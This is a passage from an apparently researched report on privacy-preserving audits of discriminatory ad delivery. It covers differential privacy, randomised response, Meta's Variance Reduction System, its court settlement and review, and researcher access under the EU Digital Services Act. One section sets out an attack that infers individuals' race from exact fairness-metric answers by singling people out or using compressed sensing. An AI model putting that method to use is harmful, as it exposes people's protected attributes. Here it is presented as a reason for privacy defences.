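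If the platform added fresh noise each time it answered the same question, an analyst could average 100 answers and reduce the noise's standard deviation from 7 impressions to 0.7, which would weaken the privacy protection. The platform should instead store its first answer and repeat it.

*The Accountability Paradox* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data, proposes giving each researcher a fixed, automatically enforced privacy budget. It warns that noise can hide small but meaningful effects in minority populations. Separate budgets also do not limit what researchers can learn by sharing their results. Ten researchers with a budget of 1 each could together extract as much as one researcher with a budget of 10.

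Privacy loss can add up when one person sees many ads. If a platform sets ε = 1 for each ad and someone sees 50 ads, that person's total ε can reach 50. A per-ad guarantee is therefore much weaker than a per-user guarantee with the same ε.

### Learning a person's race from fairness scores

Hamman and colleagues show what can go wrong when a company releases exact results. In their example, the compliance team knows everyone's race but the developers do not. The developers can submit a model's decisions and ask for the difference in acceptance rates between the two racial groups.

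Suppose the test data cover 90 white people and 10 Black people. As in the attack on LinkedIn's design, a developer singles out one person, this time by submitting a model that accepts only that person. One answer then reveals the person's race, because the white acceptance rate is 1/90, or 1.1 percentage points, higher than the Black rate if the person is white, and the Black rate is 10 points higher if the person is Black.

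A model that accepts only one person would look suspicious, but the developer can get the same information by comparing two ordinary models that differ in a single decision.

When one group is small, the developer can use compressed sensing to work out who belongs to it with far fewer questions than there are people. Hamman and colleagues tried this on American income data in which about a tenth of people were Black. They made slightly different versions of one model by adding small random changes to its scores, which left its accuracy at about 86%. Forty answers were enough to identify the race of all 100 people in the test data, and 400 were enough for 1,000 people.

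Noise can prevent this, but noise added directly to the difference in acceptance rates has to be large. Ordinary Laplace noise is scaled to the worst possible data, in which one group has only two members and changing one label could move the difference by about 50 percentage points. At ε = 1, the scale of the noise would also be about 50 percentage points.

Hamman and colleagues instead base the noise on the actual group sizes and adjust it so that the amount of noise does not itself reveal labels. For groups of 1,000 and 9,000 people, their formula gives a noise scale of about 0.7 points for one question at ε = 1. But if 40 questions shared the same total ε, the typical noise would exceed the largest possible gap.

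In their test with 100 people and 40 questions, they report an average error of 1.2 points at ε = 10, compared with 23.7 points for ordinary Laplace noise. The attacker did no better than chance in either case. But their formula implies much more noise than this for a group of ten people, so these error figures need checking.

An ad auditor can more simply add noise to the counts and calculate the gap from them. Changing one label moves only one viewer from one group's count to another's, however small the groups are. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, point out that differential privacy works well for totals of this kind. They simulated audits of software that predicted reoffending and health coverage, and found that minimising or anonymising individual records could greatly increase errors. Releasing noisy totals may therefore be both more accurate and more private than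 giving the auditor a reduced set of individual records.

### Letting people randomise their own answers

Noise added to totals protects people only if they can trust whoever holds the true labels. With randomised response, people randomise their own answers before handing them over. In the version that *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes, each person flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails.

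A woman therefore answers "female" with probability 3/4 and a man with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure that any one answer is true, but the auditor can still estimate the total:

True share of women = (share answering "female" − 0.25) ÷ 0.5

If 45% of people answer "female", women make up about 40% of the group.

This protection requires about four times as much data, because dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error. A 5-point margin therefore requires about 1,540 people instead of 385. If a trusted organisation collected 385 true answers and added Laplace noise with the same ε to the count of women, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points and barely affect the margin. In a paired-ads test, randomised labels halve the measured gap, so each ad would need about 6,300 viewers instead of 1,560.

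The method suits large platforms best. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, designed similar protections for federated learning, in which users' devices train a shared model without sending their raw data. The error in the measured gaps between groups fell rapidly as more people took part and was small for realistic numbers of participants.

With more categories, strong privacy protection requires changing more answers. For six racial groups and ε = 1, only 35% of people would keep their true answer. LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5 for its Self-ID data, which changes only about 5% of answers but gives weaker protection. If a tenth of respondents are Black, someone who saw a record listing a person as Black after the noise was added could be 91% sure that it was correct.

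Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of 4.5 is high for a method used alone, and they rely on encryption, deletion and approval rules for most of the protection. They also argue that altering the answers at the start gives a stronger guarantee than Meta's approach of adding noise to totals. Altering the answers does protect respondents from more people, including those who process the survey, but the guarantee also depends on ε, and at 4.5 the altered answers conceal little by themselves.

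People must randomise their answer only once. If someone answered the same survey every month with new coin flips, their most common answer would soon reveal the truth.

### Putting the errors in one budget

Sampling, wrong labels and noise all affect the same result, so the auditor should plan for them together. If labels shrink the true gap to a fraction k, the auditor divides the measured gap by k. This enlarges the random errors too:

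Standard error of the corrected gap = √[sampling² + noise² + (gap × u)²] ÷ k

Here "sampling" and "noise" are the standard errors that sampling and the privacy noise each add to the measured gap, "gap" is the corrected gap, and u is the standard error of k.

Suppose the true gap between two ads is 5 points, k is 0.7 and u is 0.05. Each viewer sees an ad once, but the platform still adds the noise from the earlier example, with a scale of 5 for each group. The table gives each source's contribution to the standard error after correction, in percentage points.

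| | 300 viewers per ad | 3,200 viewers per ad | 10,000 viewers per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 5.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Privacy noise | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Uncertainty about the labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total standard error | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 95% margin of error | 13.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The contributions add up as squares, so the largest one dominates. With 300 viewers per ad, the test cannot detect a 5-point gap even without the privacy noise. With 3,200, removing the noise would hardly improve the result. For 80% power, a platform needs about 3,300 viewers per ad with this noise, 3,200 without it, and about 7,500 if it sets ε at 0.1.

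For a medium-sized or large ad, moderate privacy noise adds little uncertainty to the audit result, while poor group labels add a great deal. A platform that blames privacy noise for an inconclusive audit of such an ad should publish a calculation of how much uncertainty each source adds. Including more viewers cannot reduce the uncertainty about the labels. Reducing it requires checking the labels against a larger sample of people whose group is known.

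The budget covers only random error. Adding viewers would not correct the biases from missing survey answers or from label errors linked to delivery, and it would make a wrong answer look more certain.

### How much detail to collect and how long to keep it

The auditor can use the error budget to decide which attributes to collect. If an ad will probably reach 30 disabled Hispanic women, that is too few for a useful test of that ad, even if all of them are labelled. The auditor should collect the finer categories only if they plan to pool enough ads, and should otherwise publish the smallest detectable gap or list the group as untested. They should also collect locations and dates only in as much detail as the test requires. For example, counting a whole campaign's viewers by sex does not require the hour at which each person saw the ad.

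The auditor should fix the number of viewers in advance and stop collecting labels after reaching that number. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant gap would raise the false-alarm rate above the stated 5%.

Individual labels should last only until the auditor has calculated and checked the results. LinkedIn creates its race estimates when a test begins, encrypts them immediately and deletes them after adding up the results. The software also destroys its encryption keys at the end of each session. Osoba and colleagues rejected an earlier design that would have kept a table of deliberately altered race data, because even inaccurate labels would have remained attached to members.

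An auditor who plans to delete data early needs to decide on every calculation in advance, because they can't run a missing one later. LinkedIn measures uncertainty by drawing about 1,000 random samples from the encrypted records and repeating the calculation on each, and it must do this before it deletes the records. If the platform or a regulator may dispute the result, the auditor can keep the labels for a short, fixed period for checking, then delete them.

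After deleting the labels, auditors can keep the noisy totals, the analysis code, the label error rates and the record of how much ε each release used. They have to keep the record of ε because deleting labels does not reset the privacy budget. BISG will give the same person about the same estimate next month, and an attacker could still compare the new totals with the old ones.

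## Meta's Variance Reduction System in practice

In January 2023, Meta began using many of these methods together on live housing ads in the United States. Its Variance Reduction System estimates viewers' race, counts impressions by group, adds noise to the counts, and changes an ad's bids when a group is seeing too little of the ad. Meta built the system to settle a government lawsuit. An outside reviewer has checked its figures, and independent researchers have tested its effect on real ads.

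### From a housing complaint to a working system

In August 2018, an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint alleging that Facebook's ad targeting and delivery violated the Fair Housing Act. After an investigation and long negotiations, the Justice Department filed a lawsuit and a settlement on the same day in June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing in the *Settlement Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), and no court decided whether its ad delivery had broken the law. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty at the time, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system to reduce delivery variance by sex and estimated race.

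The settlement did not specify how large the reduction had to be. If the two sides had failed to agree on targets, the settlement would have lapsed. The U.S. Department of Justice had warned that it would "proceed with the litigation" if Meta did not change its delivery enough. The two sides reached an agreement dated 6 January 2023, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

The targets set minimum levels of coverage, the percentage of ads whose delivery variance is at or below a threshold. In a letter to the judge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose in three steps during 2023. By the end of that year, 81.0% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance by estimated race of 10% or less. The variance of the other 19% could exceed 10% by any amount. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the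 problem. After two misses in a row, the government could start a dispute process that led back to the court.

The settlement set no targets for the other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as religion and disability. By October 2023, Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States and was about to add housing and job ads in Canada, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

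### Measuring the audience

The system compares an ad's audience with the eligible baseline, which gives more weight to people who see more ads. Suppose an ad's targeting matches 1,000 men who each saw 300 ads and 1,000 women who each saw 200. The baseline is then 60% men and 40% women, so the ad has no variance if it is delivered in those proportions, even though it goes mostly to men.

This baseline separates the delivery of one ad from differences in how much people use Facebook. But people who spend less time there may need housing just as much, and the fact that they will see fewer housing ads does not count as a disparity under this baseline. Neither does any imbalance in the audience the advertiser has targeted.

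According to Guidehouse, Meta measures an ad's eligible audience by sampling 6,000 eligible users each day, or all of them if there are fewer. Each sample should contain at least 75% of the number requested, and the software raises an alert if more than 1% of requests in a day fall below that level.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates their race with BISG, using a 50% threshold to classify them as white, Black, Hispanic or other. It does not keep these estimates in its user database. While an ad runs, Meta counts the ad's impressions by group, adds noise to the racial counts and compares each group's share with the baseline. If very few people see the ad on a given day, Meta adds that day's impressions to the next day's count before estimating race.

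### Changing the bids

If the shares differ from the baseline, the system changes the ad's bids. According to Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), it does this by adjusting a multiplier Meta already used to stop campaigns from spending their budgets too quickly.

In the earlier auction example, a job ad scored 0.20 for one user and 0.10 for another, and a rival ad scored 0.15 for both. If the second user belongs to an under-served group, a multiplier of 1.6 raises the ad's score for that user to 0.16, enough to beat the rival. A multiplier of 0.7 lowers the score for the first user to 0.14, so the ad loses that auction.

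Researchers have also proposed changing the auction itself. Imana and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by L. Elisa Celis and others to build limits on group exposure into the auction's rules. In 2020, Milad Nasr and Michael Tschantz proposed changing the bids instead, which is closer to what Meta does.

The correction takes time because the system must show the ad to enough people before it can measure anything, and the measurements then reach the bidding software after a delay. In tests by Imana and colleagues, the correction began to take effect after a few hours. The system has fewer chances to correct a gap when an ad has few impressions.

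### Whether the bidding software can learn race through proxies

Meta used past data and reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to train the software that chooses the adjustments. For each chance to show an ad, the software receives the latest group measurements and a list of numbers summarising the user, but not the user's sex or estimated race. It then raises or lowers the bid.

This keeps race labels, but not information about race, out of the bidding software. If Black users are under-served, the software has to raise bids more often for them than for others, and it can tell users apart only by their summaries. The system can therefore correct a racial gap only if the summaries predict race to some extent. Raising every bid equally might also change the mix, since some groups cost more to reach, but it could not correct different gaps in different ads. Facebook's Special Ad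 Audiences had already shown that online behaviour can predict sex well.

The software can narrow the gap even if it is often wrong about individuals' race. It would do so, for example, if it raised bids for a set of users that was 60% Black in an audience that was 40% Black. Meta's stated aim in adding noise is only to help prevent the system from learning individuals' demographics "with high fidelity".

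The noise hides how much any one person changes the totals. But it averages out over many ads, so the software can still learn which kinds of users tend to belong to which group, which it must do to work. In 2023 Meta was also exploring a secret rotation of the user summaries. This would make them harder for an intruder to interpret but preserve all their information, so the software could learn just as much.

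The design therefore avoids storing a list of users' races, which a thief could copy or an advertiser could misuse. An insider might still build a rough list by entering a false measurement that showed Black users as under-served, then recording whose bids the software raised. Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurate such a list would be.

### What the reviewer found

The settlement required an independent reviewer, paid by Meta and acceptable to the government, and the two sides chose Guidehouse. Each reporting period lasts four months. Guidehouse recalculates variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplies for each ad, and it tests Meta's methods on synthetic data for 10 million users and 10,000 ads.

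The table shows coverage for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The early 2023 figures come from the first report by Guidehouse.

| | Early 2023: required | Early 2023: achieved | May to August 2024: required | May to August 2024: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
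| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

In between, Guidehouse verified that Meta met the second set of targets by August 2023 and the final set that December. During 2023, the calculation included only ads that started and finished within the same four months. From January 2024 it also included ads that had started earlier, and Guidehouse found that Meta still complied. Because of this change, the table's two periods are not perfectly comparable.

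Meta met its targets, but the figures do not show how much the system contributed, because Guidehouse compares coverage only with the targets, not with the coverage the same ads would have had without the correction.

Guidehouse calculated coverage from the same totals as Meta, and its figures matched Meta's to the first decimal place. This makes an error in Meta's arithmetic unlikely. However, Guidehouse had no individual records from the live system, so it could not check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly.

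### How sampling, noise and missing impressions affect coverage

Guidehouse also tested how much Meta's methods could change the result. The table covers variance by estimated race for ads with at least 300 impressions. The first three rows use synthetic data, and the last two use real ads from May to August 2024.

| | Coverage at 5% variance | Coverage at 10% variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the eligible audience instead of counting everyone | −0.6 points | No change |
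| Adding noise | +0.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Using a BISG threshold of 60% instead of 50% | −1.3 points | +2.5 points |
| Treating ads with undersized samples or inconsistent counts as failures | −0.3 points | −0.8 points |
| Meta's margin above its target | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |

None of these effects is large enough to turn Meta's pass into a failure. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, noise changed coverage by only about 0.2 points.

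Noise can affect a single ad's measured variance much more than it affects coverage. When Meta processed the same synthetic data 30 times with fresh noise each time, one ad's measured variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, so it met the stricter threshold in some runs and failed even the looser one in others. Another ad's variance stayed between 8.25% and 8.29%. Coverage was steady because the errors of thousands of ads largely cancelled out. A regulator could therefore rely on the coverage figure and still have little idea whether a particular landlord's ad had been skewed.

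Some of the noise's effect comes from Meta replacing negative counts with zero. Guidehouse accepted this because the settlement defines impressions as ads actually shown, and their number cannot be negative.

Meta leaves out some impressions. It does not estimate race for users whose area it cannot work out or who live in areas with fewer than 100 adults, or when an ad's eligible or actual audience contains fewer than ten people. Its figures for sex leave out anyone not listed as male or female in their profile, so the system cannot detect whether non-binary users miss housing ads.

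To find out whether the omissions mattered, Guidehouse compared each ad's total in the figures for sex with its total in the figures for race. For 1.67% of ads, the totals for delivered impressions differed by more than 20%. Meta still met its targets when Guidehouse counted all of these ads as failures. This check would miss impressions absent from both totals, as well as smaller omissions.

The tests did not measure the error in BISG itself. Guidehouse ran its own version of BISG on the synthetic users and got almost the same group sizes as Meta, which shows that Meta applied the method correctly but not how accurately the method labels people. If BISG labels 70% of Black users and 10% of everyone else as Black, as in an earlier example, and the errors are unrelated to delivery, an ad with a true variance of 15% would have a measured variance of 9%. The ad would count towards the 10% target,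 and the system would receive a weaker signal to correct it.

### Running the same ad with and without the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system without access to Meta's records. Meta applies it to any ad that the advertiser declares to be a housing ad, so the researchers ran each ad twice, once with that declaration and once without it. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those. Instead they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

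The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure variance by sex and half by race, repeating each test on three audiences. They inferred race from region, using a method based on North Carolina's voter file. Each ad ran for a day with a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The two copies of an ad went to different random samples of voters, because identical ads shown to the same people would have bid against each other, so competition from other advertisers could have differed slightly between the copies.

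All 18 undeclared ads in the racial tests had a variance above 10%. With the system on, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. The system had less variance to correct by sex, because 15 of the 18 undeclared ads were already below 5%.

These results are good evidence that the system reduces racial variance. The researchers had to estimate Meta's hidden baseline from the declared ads, but the matched audiences gave nearly the same figures, and the drop in variance was large.

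The system seemed much weaker for the ads that Meta had included voluntarily. The researchers declared the hair-product ad as a housing ad, then a job ad, then a credit ad, and tested each version on three audiences.

| How the advertiser declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Not declared | 60–65% |

The estimated baseline was 42%, so the job and credit versions still had a variance above 10%. One product is not enough to establish how the system treats job ads in general, but Meta had published no targets for these ads, and nobody had to verify them.

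### Fewer people reached at a higher cost

The declared ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because an advertiser who spends the same amount and reaches fewer people pays more per person.

A likely reason is that the bidding software normally buys the cheapest results, and the correction rules some of them out. To reach an under-served group, the software may have to outbid other advertisers who also want to reach it. The researchers ran only small, one-day campaigns, so a landlord who advertises for a month could pay more or less. Their method also assumes that declaring an ad as a housing ad affects its delivery only by switching on the system.

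The lost reach can leave everybody worse off. This is a risk of levelling down, which means making groups more equal by reducing what the better-off group gets without helping the other. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the declared version. In a fifth, one group's audience shrank substantially and the other's did not grow enough to offset the loss.

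For example, if an ad for a flat reached 600 men and 400 women before a correction and 390 of each afterwards, the gap would be gone but ten fewer women would know about the flat. This would count as a complete success under the settlement's targets, because they are based only on the groups' shares.

Imana and colleagues cite simulations by Joachim Baumann and others that had predicted levelling down unless the platform shared the cost of fairness. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could require the corrected ad to receive at least as many impressions as it would have without the correction, and that it could also change its pricing so that it bears part of the cost.

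### What the settlement's measure misses

Counting impressions can hide unequal access. Imana and colleagues imagine a housing ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero because each group received 100 impressions. They recommend counting the people reached instead. Seeing an ad repeatedly may make a person more likely to respond, so an auditor could reasonably report both counts.

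Another weakness of coverage is that an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet its targets by correcting small ads and neglecting large ones. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined almost 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes figures. The largest 19% of these ads received 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet an 81% target while leaving most impressions uncorrected.

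There is no evidence that Meta did this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* states that the system would operate on all housing ads. Coverage in mid-2024 was also slightly higher for ads above 1,000 impressions than for all ads above 300, though this reveals little about the very largest ads. Guidehouse receives the impression counts for each ad, so it could check whether the ads that miss the thresholds are unusually large. Imana and colleagues recommend this check, as well as separate targets for small and large ads in future settlements.

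### Splitting the budget between groups

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. They split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with one $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

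Fairness therefore does not require the higher cost of Meta's system. Advertisers can also easily understand a budget divided between groups, whereas Meta does not report its bid adjustments or their cost. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach.

A divided budget also needs more sensitive data. The researchers could target by race because they had a voter file, but an ordinary landlord has no such list, and targeting a housing ad by race would be illegal. They suggest that Meta could use its existing race estimates to divide budgets for advertisers. Meta currently uses those estimates only to produce totals. To divide a budget, it would have to assign each user to a racial group before deciding which campaign could show them the ad. This would put race labels back into ad delivery and give up the main privacy protection of Meta's system,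 though the method would probably be cheaper and easier to explain.

### Whether the noise prevents verification

Imana and colleagues argue that the noise Meta adds makes the system harder to audit, and that Meta has not clearly explained what threat the noise guards against. They add that Meta has not disclosed ε, the parameter that sets the strength of the privacy protection, either publicly or to the reviewer.

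Guidehouse, the reviewer, has presumably seen the system's noise parameters. It states that they are defined in an agreement of 6 January 2023 between Meta and the Justice Department, and it relies on that agreement throughout its report. But the report gives no values, and the agreement does not appear to be public. The letter to the judge three days later gives the coverage targets but no ε, and the 2022 settlement specifies only a "privacy-enhanced" version of BISG. The public therefore does not know how strong the privacy protection is, or how many impressions the system collects between measurements, a figure that Imana and colleagues say Meta has also withheld.

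Imana and colleagues' complaint about the threat is partly right. Meta does say it is concerned that its bidding software could learn individuals' demographics and that staff who review the system could discover them. But it does not describe how anyone would use the reviewer's totals to do this, and Imana and colleagues point out that anybody who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can already run BISG. The totals could in principle reveal that a particular person saw a particular ad. This risk seems small, because Guidehouse receives coded ad numbers, and only for ads with at least 300 impressions, and the settlement lets Meta bind it by contract.

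The noise barely hinders Guidehouse in verifying coverage, since it changed the results by much less than Meta's margin. A bigger obstacle is that Guidehouse depends on Meta's own totals. Imana and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could run test ads and compare the results with what Meta reports for them. Noise would matter in those comparisons because Meta could blame it for any discrepancy in a single ad. If Meta published ε and the scale of the noise, anyone could calculate how large a discrepancy the noise could plausibly explain.

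### After court supervision

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, ending the court's authority, Meta's duty to report and Guidehouse's role. There appears to be no public record that the two sides extended it.

Public reporting had stopped long before then. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last covering May to August 2024. The department last updated that page on 21 January 2025, and its *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* dates from three days later. Five more four-month periods ended before the settlement expired. The settlement required Meta to send its reports to the government and the reviewer but did not require it to publish them, so the checks may have continued without public reports. Meta promised in December 2023 to post the reports "on an ongoing basis", but as of July 2026 its page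 on the system showed no later update.

In July 2025, Mitra Ebadolahi of Upturn still described the system as in use and wrote that it applied to any ad an advertiser declared as housing (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*). No public source appears to establish whether Meta still runs it, or whether anyone outside the company checks it. The settlement no longer requires the system, so if Meta does still run it, the company could weaken it or switch it off without telling anyone. The government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations ended with the settlement, though a new federal case seems unlikely now that the government has turned away from disparate impact.

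An outsider could check whether the system still affects housing ads by repeating the test with and without it. Another 36 pairs of ads, at $20 per ad, would cost $1,440. Auditors would have to rebuild the audiences around Meta's new reporting regions. If declared and undeclared ads then showed similar racial variance, Meta would have either switched the system off for housing ads or made it as weak as it seemed to be for job and credit ads.

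## Who may audit, and how misuse of the data is prevented

Both what an audit can establish and the risk to the people whose group labels it uses depend heavily on who runs it. Two outside parties examined Meta's correction system. Guidehouse relied on Meta's own totals, and the university researchers could test only the ads they had bought.

### Four possible auditors

| Auditor | Data it sees | What it can verify | Privacy risk it adds | Incentive to find fault |
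|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Everything, including bids and individual delivery records | Skew in any ad, and often its cause | Labels sit close to the ad system | Weak, because findings may lead to lawsuits |
| A reviewer the platform pays | Usually totals and documents | Calculations and procedures | Small, unless it receives individual records | Mixed, because it wants to keep both its client and its reputation |
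| A regulator | Whatever it can order the platform to hand over | The platform's statements against its records | A government may learn people's ethnic origin | Depends on politics and staffing |
| Outside researchers | Ad reports, volunteers' data and sometimes internal data | Delivery of their own test ads | More copies of the data, and lists of names sent to the platform | Strong, because striking results are easier to publish |

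The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. To limit the auditor's dependence on its client, the Act bans fees tied to the result and more than ten consecutive years of service. A paid auditor can still reject a platform's privacy arguments. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing in part that checks could endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but could not make Pornhub change.

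These audits check whether a platform has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights. They do not measure ad delivery by group, so passing one would not show that a platform's job ads reach women and men equally.

A regulator has more power. The European Commission can make a large platform explain its algorithms and can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). But the Commission's investigations are slow. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, in proceedings that had begun in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission drew on public evidence from outsiders, complaints from three national authorities, and Meta's answers.

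Regulators can reduce the risk of state surveillance by inspecting group labels on the platform's premises and taking away only totals.

Outside researchers may be too keen to find fault. Those who want internal data under the Digital Services Act must disclose their funding and any conflicts of interest, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). Disclosure doesn't address the temptation to run many tests and publish the most dramatic result, but researchers could counter it by publishing their test plan in advance.

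### An audit with the platform's help

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose giving approved auditors access to one part of the ad system. This is the relevance estimator, the software that predicts how likely a user is to respond to an ad. In Meta's auction, it produces the estimated action rate. For a job ad, the audit would work as follows:

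1. The auditor recruits volunteers who state their group and their qualifications, or asks the platform for a random sample of users who have already stated their group. The test compares only people qualified for the job.
2. The auditor uploads the ad and a separate list of people for each group.
3. The platform calculates each person's relevance score, holding inputs such as the time of day constant, and counts how many people in each group received each score.
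4. The platform adds Laplace noise to every count and returns the noisy counts.
5. The auditor compares the groups.

The auditor never sees individual scores, because a high score for an ad about disability insurance, for example, would suggest that the person is disabled or cares for someone who is. Each person adds one to a single count, so a noise scale of 1/ε is enough.

The proposal includes a calculation of how many more people the noise requires. Let α be the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, G the number of groups, S the number of possible scores and δ the accepted chance of error. Imana and colleagues prove that these sample sizes are sufficient:

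People per group without noise = (2/α²) × ln(2GS/δ)

People per group with noise = (8/α²) × ln(3GS/δ)

With two groups, 100 possible scores, a tolerated gap of 20 percentage points and 95% confidence, the audit needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it. The increase is usually about fourfold and never more than 6.34-fold.

This overstates how much moderate privacy increases the required sample. The proof reserves half of the permitted error for noise, and halving the error left for sampling quadruples the sample. In this example, the larger sample is enough for any ε above 0.1. At ε = 1 the noise is much smaller, so the auditor can reserve less error for it, and the same inequalities require only about 650 people per group. However, a tolerated gap of 20 points is very generous, and for a gap of 5 points the formula with noise gives about 30,000 people per group.

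The test can also miss large differences because it compares the groups one score at a time. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100. Each score then covers 2% of one group and none of the other, so the largest gap is 2 percentage points and the ad passes, although every man scored higher than every woman. For continuous scores, Imana and colleagues instead compare the share of each group above each threshold, which would reveal the difference. An auditor should do the same when there are 100 possible scores.

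The noise protects volunteers from the auditor but not from the platform. Because the auditor uploads a separate list for each group, the platform can probably work out which group each list represents. Volunteers should know this before they consent. An encrypted calculation like LinkedIn's could hide the labels from the platform but would complicate the system.

Nobody appears to have built this audit for a live ad platform. It would isolate the platform's predictions from rival advertisers' bids, whereas a paired-ads test can only hold those bids equal for both ads. Because rival bids also affect delivery, equal scores would not guarantee equal delivery.

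### How a platform could cheat

The proposal depends on the platform running its real software and reporting the results honestly. Since the auditor uses a special interface, the platform always knows when an audit is under way. It could answer with a fairer model than the one that ranks real ads, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to emit less during official tests. It could also change the counts slightly and blame the noise for any discrepancy.

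Imana and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a platform is honest where the law requires the audit, because a platform caught cheating would face penalties and bad publicity. They compare this with financial auditing, which is useful despite occasional fraud. The comparison is weakened because financial auditors can check a company's accounts with its bank and customers, whereas nobody outside the platform has a copy of its relevance scores.

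The auditor could independently check the reported scores by running the same ad live, aimed at the same volunteers. If the platform reported equal scores for men and women but showed the ad mostly to men, it would have to explain the difference. Bids from other advertisers might be the reason, so a regulator would then need to compare the reported scores with the live system's logs.

A platform can also give researchers faulty data by mistake. In a project called Social Science One, Facebook gave researchers data on how users shared web links. It cited the GDPR and added noise for differential privacy. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found that the data did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook had accidentally left out about half of its American users. The privacy noise had not caused the error, but researchers could not have found it by studying the noisy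 data alone.

### What ad repositories report

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable archive of their ads, called an ad repository. For each ad, the archive must give the content, advertiser, dates, main targeting criteria and total number of people reached. The platform must also give figures by country for any groups the advertiser targeted, but the Act doesn't require figures for other groups.

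Meta's Ad Library reports the reach of ads in the EU by age and gender. In December 2025, TikTok promised similar figures in binding commitments to the European Commission. With such data, a researcher could see, without buying an ad or labelling anyone, that an ad for a mechanic's job had reached mostly men. The major ad repositories do not appear to report reach by ethnic origin, religion or disability.

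Repositories also omit the eligible audience. A researcher could compare ads for two vacancies with the same targeting and dates, but the employers' budgets and objectives might differ. Repositories are therefore better for deciding which ads to test than for proving what caused a gap.

Some companies have fought the repositories in court. Peers reports that Amazon won a temporary delay in publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice then overturned the delay. EU courts also refused to grant delays to Pornhub and XVideos. Amazon's concern was its advertisers' confidential business information, not the privacy of people who see ads.

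### Requests for internal data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers ask platforms directly for publicly accessible data. They must apply to a national regulator for "vetted researcher" status to get internal data. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases because many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

The procedure for internal data opened in late October 2025. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying with a colleague on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content. Coimisiún na Meán refused in February 2026 because the application failed five of seven criteria. The team had not justified its data request or shown that it could keep the data secure. It had also not proved that its members were university researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta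 and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, saying they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application.

By 19 May 2026, the European Commission had counted 49 applications from researchers for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act, some of them about advertising transparency (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a talk that regulators had still approved no applications, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

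According to Weller, applicants need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment, and security that meets an international standard, and they must apply separately for each platform. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* adds that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough.

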